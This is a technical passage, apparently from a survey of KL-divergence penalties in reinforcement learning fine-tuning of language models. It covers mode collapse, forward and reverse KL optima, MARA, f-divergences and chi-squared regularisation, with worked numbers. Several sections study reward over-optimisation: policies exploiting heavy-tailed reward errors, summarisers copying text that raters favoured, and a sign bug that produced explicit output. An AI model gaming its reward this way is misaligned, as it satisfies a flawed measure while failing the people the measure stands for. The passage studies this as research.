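If a policy generates eighteen sensible tokens and then two strange ones, most of the reverse-KL penalty falls on the strange ones. A token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives 0.001 adds 6.8 nats to the KL estimate, which lowers the reward by 0.68 when β is 0.1. A bad pattern that affects 30% of outputs appears about 150 times in a batch of 512, so training has many examples to correct, provided that the code estimates the KL properly. A supervised loss reduces the pattern only indirectly, by raising the probability of other text.

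### Speed and variety during training

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* argues for reverse KL on the basis of speed. Its analysis concerns divergence from the target, which includes the reward, and it applies to the reverse-KL penalty because training with the penalty minimises exactly that divergence. Suppose two outputs each have a probability of 0.30 under the policy, and the target gives them 0.50 and 0.01. In units of the learning rate, one step on forward KL widens the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.49, and one step on reverse KL widens it by 1.17. Reverse KL therefore quickly adjusts the relative probabilities of outputs that the policy already produces, but it is slow to restore rare ones, as the film example showed.

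The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a reverse-KL step favours whichever of two equally good outputs already has the higher probability under the policy. Suppose the target gives two good answers 0.45 each and a bad one 0.10, while the policy gives them 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. Ignoring a normalising constant shared by all three, a reverse-KL step raises the log-probabilities of the good answers by 0.42 and 0.16, while a forward-KL step raises them by 0.15 and 0.40.

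The paper presents this as an advantage, since the policy soon reliably produces some high-reward answer. It is a drawback for a developer who wants variety, because stopping early under reverse KL may leave a lopsided policy. The theorem also assumes that each output has its own adjustable parameter, whereas outputs in a real language model share parameters.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how the penalty affects variety in a task small enough to analyse. A one-layer transformer learned to write a path between two nodes in a 100-node network. It first imitated ten random paths for each pair of nodes, then received a reward of 1 for every valid path it generated.

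Without the penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its paths became less and less varied. By the end, a hundred samples for the same pair all gave the same path, and accuracy on unseen pairs had begun to drop. With the penalty, the model kept producing many different paths but did not reach full accuracy in training. Stronger penalties preserved more variety but lowered accuracy further.

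Wang and colleagues derive the trade-off from a version of the exponential formula for single steps. When training settles, the probability of each next step is either zero or proportional to

base model's probability · exp( p/λ )

where p is the chance that the step leads to a valid path and λ is the strength of the penalty. Consider a choice between a step that always works and one that never does, when the base model gives the good step a probability of 1%. With λ at 0.2 the trained model takes the good step 60% of the time, and with λ at 0.5 only 7%. A penalty of the same strength does little harm if the base model already favours good steps. This may explain why some researchers find that the penalty helps and others that it holds training back.

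The penalty can keep the policy from dropping an alternative, but because of the zero in the formula, it does not bring back one that the policy has already dropped completely. The experiment used node labels rather than natural language, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not the size of the effect in a large model.

### Inherited flaws and decisive tokens

The property that preserves variety also preserves the reference's faults. When two outputs earn the same reward, the policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference, whether that ratio reflects good style or a stereotype. If supervised fine-tuning has already made the reference stop producing a phrase that people use, the penalty helps to keep that phrase out of the policy's outputs.

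In an early case, one of Jaques and colleagues' three penalised variants produced runs of repeated notes. They suspected that the cause was the frozen network, which strongly favoured repetition. The evidence is mainly what they heard, because by their own measure only 0.03% of that variant's notes were excessively repeated.

A policy can also exploit a behaviour that the reference already has. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers with the penalty in place, and the models with the most human feedback copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The initial model already copied some of the time, and the people comparing summaries tended to reward copying because it made accuracy easy. Making an existing behaviour more frequent increases the KL far less than introducing a new one.

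Another accident in the same project showed that fluent text can still be bad. A bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the model regularised towards natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text.

Defenders of the penalty can answer that developers choose the reference and can improve it. In the summarisation experiments, policies that started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries copied whole sentences only 6% and 30% of the time. The reward can also correct a specific fault, but only if the fault lowers the reward. If the reference makes one completion nine times as likely as another, an extra reward of 0.22 for the second makes them equally likely when β is 0.1.

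Another objection is that the penalty can hinder exploration. The success of a long answer may depend on one or two tokens, such as a carried digit in a sum, and the reference may give the right token a low probability. If that probability is one in a thousand and success earns a reward of 1, the best policy chooses the right token 96% of the time with β at 0.1 but only 13% of the time with β at 0.2. Even with the lower β, the policy must produce the token by chance before it can learn from the reward.

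Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty! Boosting Exploration on Critical Tokens to Enhance RL Fine-Tuning*, studied critical tokens in a small model learning arithmetic. They weakened the penalty where the pretrained model was uncertain, and reinforcement learning became more efficient. They kept the penalty on the other tokens, so their work is a case against a uniform penalty rather than against reverse KL.

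### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The penalty can fail even when training finds the exact optimum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a measured reward equal to true quality plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are more common than under an exponential distribution, a policy can get an enormous measured reward while staying close to the reference, without improving true quality.

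A numerical case shows how. Suppose that outputs with an error of at least a million have a total probability of 10^−12 under the reference. A policy that moves one thousandth of its probability to them raises its average measured reward by about 1,000. The reverse KL is

0.001 · log( 0.001 / 10^−12 ) + 0.999 · log 0.999 = 0.02 nats

The penalty is negligible at any ordinary beta. The other 99.9% of outputs are no better or worse than before, so the extra reward brings people almost no benefit.

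This is because the penalty grows with the logarithm of an output's rarity. If the probability of an error larger than t falls like 1/t², as in this example, the penalty for reaching such errors grows like 2 · log t, while the reward grows like t. If the errors have no upper limit, Z in the exponential formula is infinite for every beta, and the objective has no best policy. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the penalty grows like t²/2 and eventually exceeds the reward.

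The supervised anchor does not prevent this failure either, because the same policy has a forward KL of only 0.001 nats. Limiting the reward does help. A checker that gives 0 or 1 cannot make an error of a million, and developers can clip the output of a learned reward model. Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme values in openly available reward models and found results consistent with light tails. The failure is therefore possible, but they did not observe it in those models, and they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

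### Recipes that drop the penalty

Several well-known open recipes from 2025 for training reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, drop the penalty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, argue that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so restricting that distance is unnecessary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that a learned reward model becomes unreliable when the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on, but a program that checks answers does not, so the penalty loses one of its original purposes. Mistral AI (2025), in *Magistral*, adds that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty and that running a reference model was not worth the computation.

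These arguments apply mainly to tasks with checkable answers. They give little evidence about whether a policy's language stays varied or its words keep their human meanings, because a checker of final answers measures neither. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, the original reason for staying near the reference still applies.

Other developers kept the penalty but loosened it. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reports that it helped to keep long training runs stable and varied when the starting model had already learned to reason. To stop the penalty from halting progress, the developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. Because the reference then follows the policy, the penalty no longer keeps the model's language close to that of the starting model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the best penalty strength varied by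 domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none could work better.

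## The case that reward and penalty strength matter more than direction

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the direction of the KL divergence, on which the cases for both anchors largely rest, explains little about diversity. A large model is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks under either divergence, so they examine the target itself. They find that, at common settings, the policy that maximises the whole objective puts most of its probability around a single peak. Successful training then produces a collapsed policy, and neither better optimisation nor more computation would help.

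The preprint concluded that coverage depends primarily on the strength of the penalty and on the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), more carefully states that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly determine the target. It still holds that both directions tend to concentrate the target when the penalty is weak or when all correct answers earn the same reward. The conference version is easier to defend because the two penalties have different optima.

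### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

With a forward-KL penalty, training maximises

Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · KL(reference || π)

The only part of the penalty that depends on the policy is the cross-entropy, so this is the same as maximising

Σ π(y) · R(y) + β · Σ reference(y) · log π(y)

with the probabilities adding up to one. A little extra probability on output y raises this sum at the rate

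R(y) + β · reference(y) / π(y)

At the optimum, the rate must be the same for every output. Otherwise, moving probability from an output with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. If Λ (lambda) stands for the common rate, solving for the policy gives

π(y) = β · reference(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

Λ must be larger than the highest reward, because probabilities are positive. The sum of the probabilities increases as Λ falls towards the highest reward and shrinks to zero as Λ grows. Exactly one value of Λ makes the sum equal one. That value generally has no closed formula, whereas the optimum under reverse KL has the explicit exponential form.

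The supervised anchor is a forward-KL penalty with human text as the reference, so its optimum has the same form, with α in place of β. The formula must be amended for outputs that the reference never produces. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if such an output has a higher reward than anything the reference does produce, Λ can equal that output's reward, and the output then gets the remaining probability. This is why the rewarded string that was absent from the human data made up 90% of the outputs in the earlier case.

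It is tempting to assume that training with this penalty behaves like fitting a model by forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that it does not. A gradient step on the forward KL from a fixed target is, as before, proportional to target(y) − π(y). A step on the penalised objective is instead proportional to

π(y) · ( R(y) − average reward ) + β · ( reference(y) − π(y) )

To write this as β times a difference between some target and the policy, the target would have to be

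reference(y) + π(y) · ( R(y) − average reward ) / β

This expression contains π, so the supposed target changes whenever the policy changes. It stays fixed only if every output gets the same reward, in which case there is nothing to learn from the reward.

The difference matters most for outputs that the policy has almost stopped producing. Suppose the reference gives a correct answer a probability of 0.02, but the policy has nearly lost it. The reward term is multiplied by π(y), so it is close to zero, and the remaining pull is β times 0.02. A wrong answer with the same reference probability would get the same pull, because the penalty restores the reference's probabilities whether or not the answers are correct. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that generating many answers, keeping those with high rewards and fine-tuning on them comes close to real forward-KL training towards a target that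 includes the reward.

Forward KL still has an advantage when the model has nearly lost an output. It pulls the output back with a strength of β times the reference probability, while reverse KL's step is close to zero. Comparing only the optima of the two penalties does not show this advantage.

### Ratios between two answers

Under reverse KL, the exponential form multiplies the reference's ratio between two answers by exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β ). Under forward KL, the corresponding ratio is

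π(a) / π(b) = [ reference(a) / reference(b) ] · ( Λ − R(b) ) / ( Λ − R(a) )

If the two answers earn the same reward, the reward terms cancel in both formulas, leaving only the ratio of the answers' probabilities under the reference model. An answer that was ten times rarer than another equally correct one stays ten times rarer, for either direction and any β. A developer who weakens the penalty to bring out rare solutions will get more correct answers in total, but in the same proportions.

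When two answers have equal reference probabilities, a small difference in reward makes one far more likely than the other under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues take a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The ideal policy then produces the better answer more than 2.6 × 10^43 times as often as the other. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the same gap gives a factor of 148. Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus doesn't help, because the ratio still depends exponentially on the reward gap in the same way.

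*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same exponential formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference does. The proof is correct, but it allows probabilities as small as one in 10^43, and no one would ever see an answer that unlikely.

Forward KL has a much milder effect in this case. If only these two answers are possible and they earn rewards of 1 and 0.9, the better answer becomes about 200 times as likely as the other. The policy still concentrates heavily on one answer, so the conference paper's claim holds. But a batch of 512 samples would usually contain the weaker answer two or three times, and the policy could keep learning from it.

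When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β decides which answer wins. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common output earns 0.75 and a rarer one earns 1.0, with log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. Under reverse KL, the two are equally likely when

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) = 0.132

The ideal policy gives more probability to the common output when β is above this value, and to the better output when β is below it. The simulated policies switched outputs between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

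### Three answers and two penalties

Suppose the reference assigns a probability of 0.20 to a common correct answer, 0.02 to a rare correct answer and 0.78 in total to a set of wrong answers. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, Λ is 1.024 under forward KL.

| | Reward | Reference | Optimum under reverse KL | Optimum under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 1 | 0.20 | 0.909 | 0.840 |
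| Rare correct answer | 1 | 0.02 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 0.78 | 0.0002 | 0.076 |

The ratio between the correct answers stays at ten to one under both penalties, as expected from the theory. The wrong answers keep more than 400 times as much probability under forward KL as under reverse KL.

This limits the claim that direction is secondary. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, Λ is at most 1 + β, so with β at 0.1 no output falls below one eleventh of its reference probability under forward KL. Under reverse KL, an output can fall to about one 22,000th. On their 2026 project page, GX-Chen and colleagues warn that the forward-KL target "may not be mass covering". That is true in the sense that the target doesn't spread evenly over good answers, but it does keep a minimum fraction of each output's reference probability. For someone trying to preserve human language, that minimum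 protects phrases the reward model undervalues, but it protects the reference's mistakes equally well.

Comparing the two penalties at the same β exaggerates the difference, however, because the same β need not mean the same strength in both. When rewards are only 0 or 1, both optimal policies keep the reference model's proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones, so they can differ only in the total probability they give to correct answers. A reverse-KL penalty with β of about 0.27 therefore has the same optimum as the forward-KL penalty in the table. On any task with these rewards, each direction can produce every optimal policy that the other can, using a different β.

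Dymetman proposes setting the desired share of correct answers instead of the penalty strength β, because the same β leads to different shares with different reference models. To reach 90% correct under a reverse-KL penalty, β has to be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A forward-KL penalty needs a β about half as large in both cases.

The equivalence no longer holds when rewards take more than two values. For example, three answers might have equal probability under the reference model and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. A forward-KL penalty with β at 0.1 and a reverse-KL penalty with β at 0.35 both leave 3% on the worst answer. The forward optimum gives the other two 74% and 23%, and the reverse optimum gives them 55% and 42%. At the same rate of bad answers, reverse KL divides probability more evenly between the two good ones, the opposite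 of what one would expect from the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering". Learned reward models give graded scores, so with them the choice of direction changes the optimum in a way that adjusting β cannot undo.

### Agreement for small moves

The two directions also agree when the policy stays close to the reference. Suppose the reference gives two answers 0.5 each and the policy moves to 0.55 and 0.45. The divergences are

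- forward: 0.5 · log(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.45) = 0.00503 nats
- reverse: 0.55 · log(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 · log(0.45/0.5) = 0.00501 nats

To see why, write u(y) for the relative change in an output's probability, so that π(y) = reference(y) · (1 + u(y)). Expanding the logarithms gives

- forward KL = Σ reference(y) · ( u²/2 − u³/3 + … )
- reverse KL = Σ reference(y) · ( u²/2 − u³/6 + … )

The two divergences have identical leading terms, and the remaining terms are negligible while u is small. Their optima also agree when the penalty is strong. In the three-answer example with β raised to 10, the share of correct answers rises from 22% to 23.8% under both directions.

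The approximation requires the relative change in each output's probability to be small. Suppose a policy reduces a phrase's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 and spreads the difference over everything else. Less than one hundredth of the total probability has moved, yet the forward KL is 0.036 nats and the reverse KL is 0.009. The two directions can therefore differ when a policy loses rare expressions, even if it has hardly changed overall. Training also often moves the policy much further. Ziegler and colleagues held the divergence at values such as 10 nats, where the approximation no longer applies.

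### Changing the reward instead of the penalty

If both directions preserve the imbalance between equally good answers, the remedy has to come from somewhere else. GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes a batch of sampled answers and a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good answers, it picks the one that the reference finds most likely and calls it the anchor, z. (This use of the word has nothing to do with anchors as terms in the objective.) Every good answer y then receives the reward

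R(z) + β · log [ reference(z) / reference(y) ]

and the other answers keep their original rewards. Under reverse KL, the bonus exactly cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In the three-answer example, the rare correct answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.23 and the two correct answers get 0.5 each. No choice of β or direction could have achieved that with the original rewards.

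The bonus has this effect only under reverse KL. Under forward KL with the same β, a reward of 1.23 would raise the rare answer's probability to 0.85 and leave the common one at 0.09. A second version of the method gives good answers the anchor's reward and also replaces their reference probability in the penalty with the anchor's. This version is equivalent to the first under reverse KL, and under forward KL it gives each correct answer a probability of 0.46.

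GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking the language model Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often, and they were as good at producing valid answers as the runs with ordinary training.

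For a task whose answers can't be checked automatically, they used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations, then generated ten answers to each test prompt. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two reinforcement learning algorithms that score each sampled answer against others for the same prompt. The last column shows the estimated number of meaningfully different answers among the ten.

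| | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard error of each count of distinct answers is about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's gain over GRPO and RLOO could be due to chance. The forward-KL version produced more distinct answers than the reverse-KL version, but this lead could also be due to chance. Every trained model gave less varied answers than the model before training when variety was measured by the average distance between the answers' meanings.

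In the third test, a chemical language model searched for drug candidates by writing molecules as strings of characters. With 10,000 evaluations of the reward, MARA raised the number of unique molecules with a reward above 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. The number of structurally distinct groups did not rise. When the researchers doubled the weight on the reward, the baseline found more molecules than MARA in three of four comparisons. Overall, the experiments clearly support MARA on the task with two answers but only weakly support it elsewhere.

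MARA also weakens the main strength of a reverse-KL penalty, which is suppressing strings that are very unlikely under the reference. The bonus grows with an answer's rarity, so a string with a probability of e^−100 under the reference gets about 10 extra points of reward when β is 0.1, if it passes the threshold. If that string is gibberish that the reward model scores highly by mistake, the bonus cancels the penalty, and the optimal policy produces the gibberish as often as the best ordinary answer. In open-ended text, a huge number of strange but acceptable answers may pass the threshold, and making each as likely as an ordinary answer would give them most of the total probability. If people use one phrase ten times as often as another, making the two equally common also departs from human language.

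### Collapse beyond the target

In the runs with two integers, both answers earned the same reward, so in theory the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio between them. The base model gave 1 the higher probability, and most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but the others settled on 2. The optimal policy never makes 2 more likely than 1, so something during training must have pushed those runs away from it.

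*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes a mechanism that could do this. When training maximises average reward and each outcome has its own parameter, the log-ratio between outcomes a and b changes at the rate

π(a) · ( R(a) − average reward ) − π(b) · ( R(b) − average reward )

Each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability. In the three-answer example, both correct answers start 0.78 above the average reward, but the common one moves at a rate of 0.156 and the rare one at 0.016. The common answer's lead therefore grows, which makes its next update larger still. Without any penalty, the equations give a ratio between the correct answers that rises from 10 to about 50 by the time 90% of answers are correct, and to about 170 at 99%. The growth then slows because the correct answers' reward is barely above average.

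The paper calls collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation, "as long as the objective remains expected return", but adding a KL penalty changes the objective. If the ratio has reached 170, a reverse-KL penalty with β at 0.1 gives the rare answer an advantage of 0.28 over the common one, which pushes the ratio back towards 10. The correction is slow because it too is multiplied by the rare answer's small probability. For a penalised objective, then, the theorem describes how the policy changes during training, while GX-Chen and colleagues' ratio result describes where it ends up. A policy whose training stops early can be much less varied than its target.

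The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. This removes the multiplier, and without a penalty the policy settles at probabilities proportional to reward. In the three-answer example, each correct answer ends up with probability 0.5 and any wrong answer with probability 0. In practice, the algorithm estimates each outcome's probability from its share of a sampled group of answers, with a lower limit so that rare outcomes don't receive huge rewards.

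The researchers tested inverse probability scaling on puzzles with several valid solutions and measured what share of those solutions the trained model found. They used Gemma 3 with four billion parameters and applied a KL penalty with both inverse probability scaling and GRPO. The share was 16% with GRPO and 44% with inverse probability scaling for causal graphs, 32% and 90% for block structures that match a view from above, and 9.5% and 61% for logical rules. These gains are far larger than MARA's on open-ended questions, but the puzzles suit the method because the same solution can turn up several times in a group. With groups of only four answers, the share for causal graphs was 18%. In a conversation, every sampled reply is worded differently, so each would make up the same fraction of its group and the scaling would change nothing unless someone first sorted the replies by meaning.

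A policy can also miss its target because it cannot represent that target. Dymetman argues that this is usually the case for language models, and that weakening a reverse-KL penalty then leads to collapse even when the target is varied. In his example, sequences have three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its last token repeats the first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy sees only the previous token when it chooses the next, so it cannot match the last token to the first while varying the middle one freely.

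With β at 0.2, the best policy found in training gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single token. With β at 0.1, it gave 97% to just one sequence. The reference restricted to correct answers, which is the target in the limit of small β, gives almost half its probability to the six sequences that the policy dropped. Dymetman also fitted the same kind of policy by forward KL from that restricted reference, which differs from penalising forward KL from the reference itself. The fitted policy stayed much closer to the target's variety, but only 39% of its sequences were correct, compared with 35% for the reference.

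## The case for divergences between the two directions

In Dymetman's small example, training with a reverse-KL penalty produced correct but repetitive sequences, while fitting by forward KL produced varied sequences that were mostly wrong. Several research groups have looked for a compromise among the f-divergences, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL.

### A family that contains both directions

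An f-divergence starts from the ratio u of the policy's probability for an output to the reference's. One applies a function f to each ratio and averages the results over the reference's outputs:

D_f(π || reference) = Σ reference(y) · f( π(y) / reference(y) )

The function must have f(1) = 0 and be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as u grows. If f(u) = −log u, the sum is the forward KL. If f(u) = u · log u, the reference's probability cancels the denominator of u, and the sum is the reverse KL. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f does not change the sum, because u − 1 averages to zero over the reference's outputs. Two papers may therefore give different functions for the same divergence.

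The table gives several functions with their slopes, f′, and applies each divergence to the two policies from the film example.

| Divergence | f(u) | Slope f′(u) | Collapsed policy | Policy favouring the garbled reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| Alpha (values for α = 0.5) | (u^α − αu − 1 + α) / (α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(α−1)) / (1 − α) | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
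| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | 0.61 | 8.50 |

The divergences have different scales, so only values in the same row are comparable. Forward KL penalises the collapsed policy 3.6 times as heavily as the other policy, while Jensen-Shannon and the alpha divergence with α = 0.5 penalise it 1.4 times as heavily. Jensen-Shannon adds the KL divergences of the policy and the reference from their average, so swapping the policy and the reference doesn't change it.

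Apart from a factor of two, chi-squared is the alpha divergence with α = 2, so it lies beyond reverse KL rather than between the two KL directions. The garbled reply alone accounts for 8.41 of the chi-squared value of 8.50 in the table.

For the alpha divergences, α = 0 here means forward KL and α = 1 means reverse KL, as in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) and *APO* (2025) use the opposite numbering, so their α = 0.3 is α = 0.7 here. This α is unrelated to the weight of the supervised loss in earlier sections.

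Researchers use f-divergences both as penalties for leaving the reference and as distances to a fixed target that already includes the reward. When the divergence is a penalty, the choice of f changes which policy is optimal. With a fixed target, the optimal policy is the target for any f, and f only affects how training approaches the target and which policy training produces if the model can't match it. The two uses are easy to confuse because they are equivalent for reverse KL with the exponential target, though not for forward KL.

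### The best policy under any penalty

With an f-divergence as the penalty, training maximises

Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ reference(y) · f( π(y) / reference(y) )

The derivation follows the one for forward KL. A little extra probability on output y raises this objective at the rate R(y) − β · f′(u), which at the optimum equals the same number Λ for every output that the policy produces. Solving for the policy gives

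π(y) = reference(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (R(y) − Λ) / β )

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′, and Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

For reverse KL, f′ is log u + 1 and its inverse is an exponential, so Λ becomes a constant factor and the result is the familiar reference(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z. For forward KL, f′ is −1/u, which gives β · reference(y) / (Λ − R(y)), the formula from the previous section. Leaving Λ out of the inverse and dividing by a normalising constant at the end works only for reverse KL.

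The general formula requires that the reference give every output some probability, that f′ be strictly increasing so that it has an inverse, and that f′(u) fall without limit as u approaches zero. The last condition makes the rate for an output grow without limit as its probability shrinks, so the best policy never gives it zero probability. Both KL directions, Jensen-Shannon and the alpha divergences with α between 0 and 1 satisfy this condition.

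Chi-squared does not, because its slope is only −2 at u = 0. For a low enough reward, the formula would give a negative probability, and the best policy sets the probability to exactly zero:

π(y) = reference(y) · max( 0, 1 + (R(y) − Λ) / (2β) )

In the earlier example, where the two correct answers start at 0.20 and 0.02 and the wrong answers at 0.78, the wrong answers keep 35% of the probability if β is 0.2 and none if β is 0.11 or less. A phrase that people use but the reward model scores too low could disappear in the same way.

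Chi-squared limits increases in probability much more tightly than reverse KL does. In the earlier case of a rewarded string with a reference probability of one in a thousand, with β at 0.1, the best policy produces the string 96% of the time under reverse KL but only 0.6% of the time under chi-squared. Under chi-squared in this case, no rare output can rise above about six times its reference probability.

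Whatever f is, two outputs with the same reward keep the reference's ratio, as they do under the two KL penalties. The choice of f matters when rewards are graded. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, where each penalty's β leaves 3% on the worst answer, the best two answers get

- 74% and 23% under forward KL
- 63% and 34% under the alpha divergence with α = 0.5
- 55% and 42% under reverse KL
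- 51% and 46% under chi-squared.

An intermediate penalty gives an intermediate split, and chi-squared gives the most even one.

### Preference training with other penalties

The general optimum also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

R(y) = β · f′( π(y) / reference(y) ) + Λ

Two responses to the same prompt share the same Λ, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Wang and colleagues use this to extend direct preference optimization (DPO) to other divergences. Their method, f-DPO, trains the policy on pairs of responses that people have compared, with the loss

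−log σ( β · f′(u of the preferred response) − β · f′(u of the rejected response) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. Like ordinary DPO, the method needs no samples from the policy. It excludes chi-squared, because an output with zero probability adds an unknown quantity to its equation, and this quantity doesn't cancel.

The divergence determines how far the policy must move to fit a comparison. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to 73% confidence in the human choice. If β is 0.1 and the preferred response stays at its reference probability, the policy reaches that difference under reverse KL when the rejected response is 22,000 times less likely than under the reference, but under forward KL when it is only 11 times less likely.

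Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. They generated 25 responses to each test prompt. In the table, accuracy measures agreement with human preferences. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap, so lower values mean more variety, and distinct-2 measures the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

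| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.7 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Moving from reverse KL towards forward KL, variety rises and accuracy falls, with small exceptions. Jensen-Shannon is almost as accurate as reverse KL but adds little variety. Accuracy under forward KL is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two replies, so that model may be varied mainly because it learned little from the comparisons. The table has one result for each divergence, and the same β restrains a policy by different amounts under different divergences. A reverse-KL run with a larger β would also have stayed closer to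 the starting model and might have been just as varied.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. Reverse KL again gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. At the same divergence from the reference model, f-DPO also reached a higher reward than PPO with the same kind of penalty, even though PPO had access to the true reward.

### Chi-squared against over-optimisation

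In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) want better protection against over-optimisation rather than more variety. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Those comparisons involve responses from the reference model. The coverage coefficient, a standard measure of how far a policy strays beyond those responses, is the average of π(y)/reference(y) over the policy's outputs. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, so it is 9.5 for the film policy that favours the garbled reply.

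KL uses the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can stay small even when coverage is very poor. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy gained about 1,000 points of false reward for a reverse KL of only 0.02 nats. The chi-squared divergence of that policy is about a million, so with β at 0.1 the chi-squared penalty is about 100,000 points, far more than the gain.

Huang and colleagues add reverse KL to chi-squared so that it can be used in a DPO-style loss. The slope of the combined function contains log u plus a multiple of u. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, so the unknown constant cancels, and the multiple of u heavily penalizes large increases. They call the method χPO and describe it as a one-line change to DPO.

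With equal weights on the two functions in the table, the slope is log u + 2u − 1. Suppose β is 0.1, the reward difference is again 1, and the rejected response stays at its reference probability. The preferred response would have to become 22,000 times as likely as in the reference under DPO, but only 5.2 times as likely under the mixed penalty. The policy could instead produce the same reward difference by making the rejected response about 3,000 times less likely, so the mixed penalty guards against invention much better than against omission.

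The main result is a guarantee that χPO can do nearly as well as another policy with a number of comparisons that depends on how well the data covers that policy. Earlier analyses of simplified models found that for ordinary PPO and DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy that training could have chosen. Huang and colleagues also show that DPO with a supervised term, the method Liu and colleagues defended, lacks χPO's guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which it isn't for large language models.

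The guarantee for χPO assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The same paper proves that no method can have an equally strong guarantee for more general preferences. The theory concerns average reward, and a policy can earn a high reward even if its responses vary very little.

### Training towards a fixed target

Distributional policy gradients start from an explicit target distribution. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) describes how Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman used them in 2021 for controlled text generation. The target could be the curse-free distribution from Korbak and colleagues' example, or it could set how often something should appear. If 20% of the reference model's biographies are about women, multiplying the probability of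 each of these by four and normalising gives a target with 50%. This doesn't change the relative probabilities among the biographies of women or among the rest. A reward for single texts can't express this goal directly, because the goal concerns the whole distribution.

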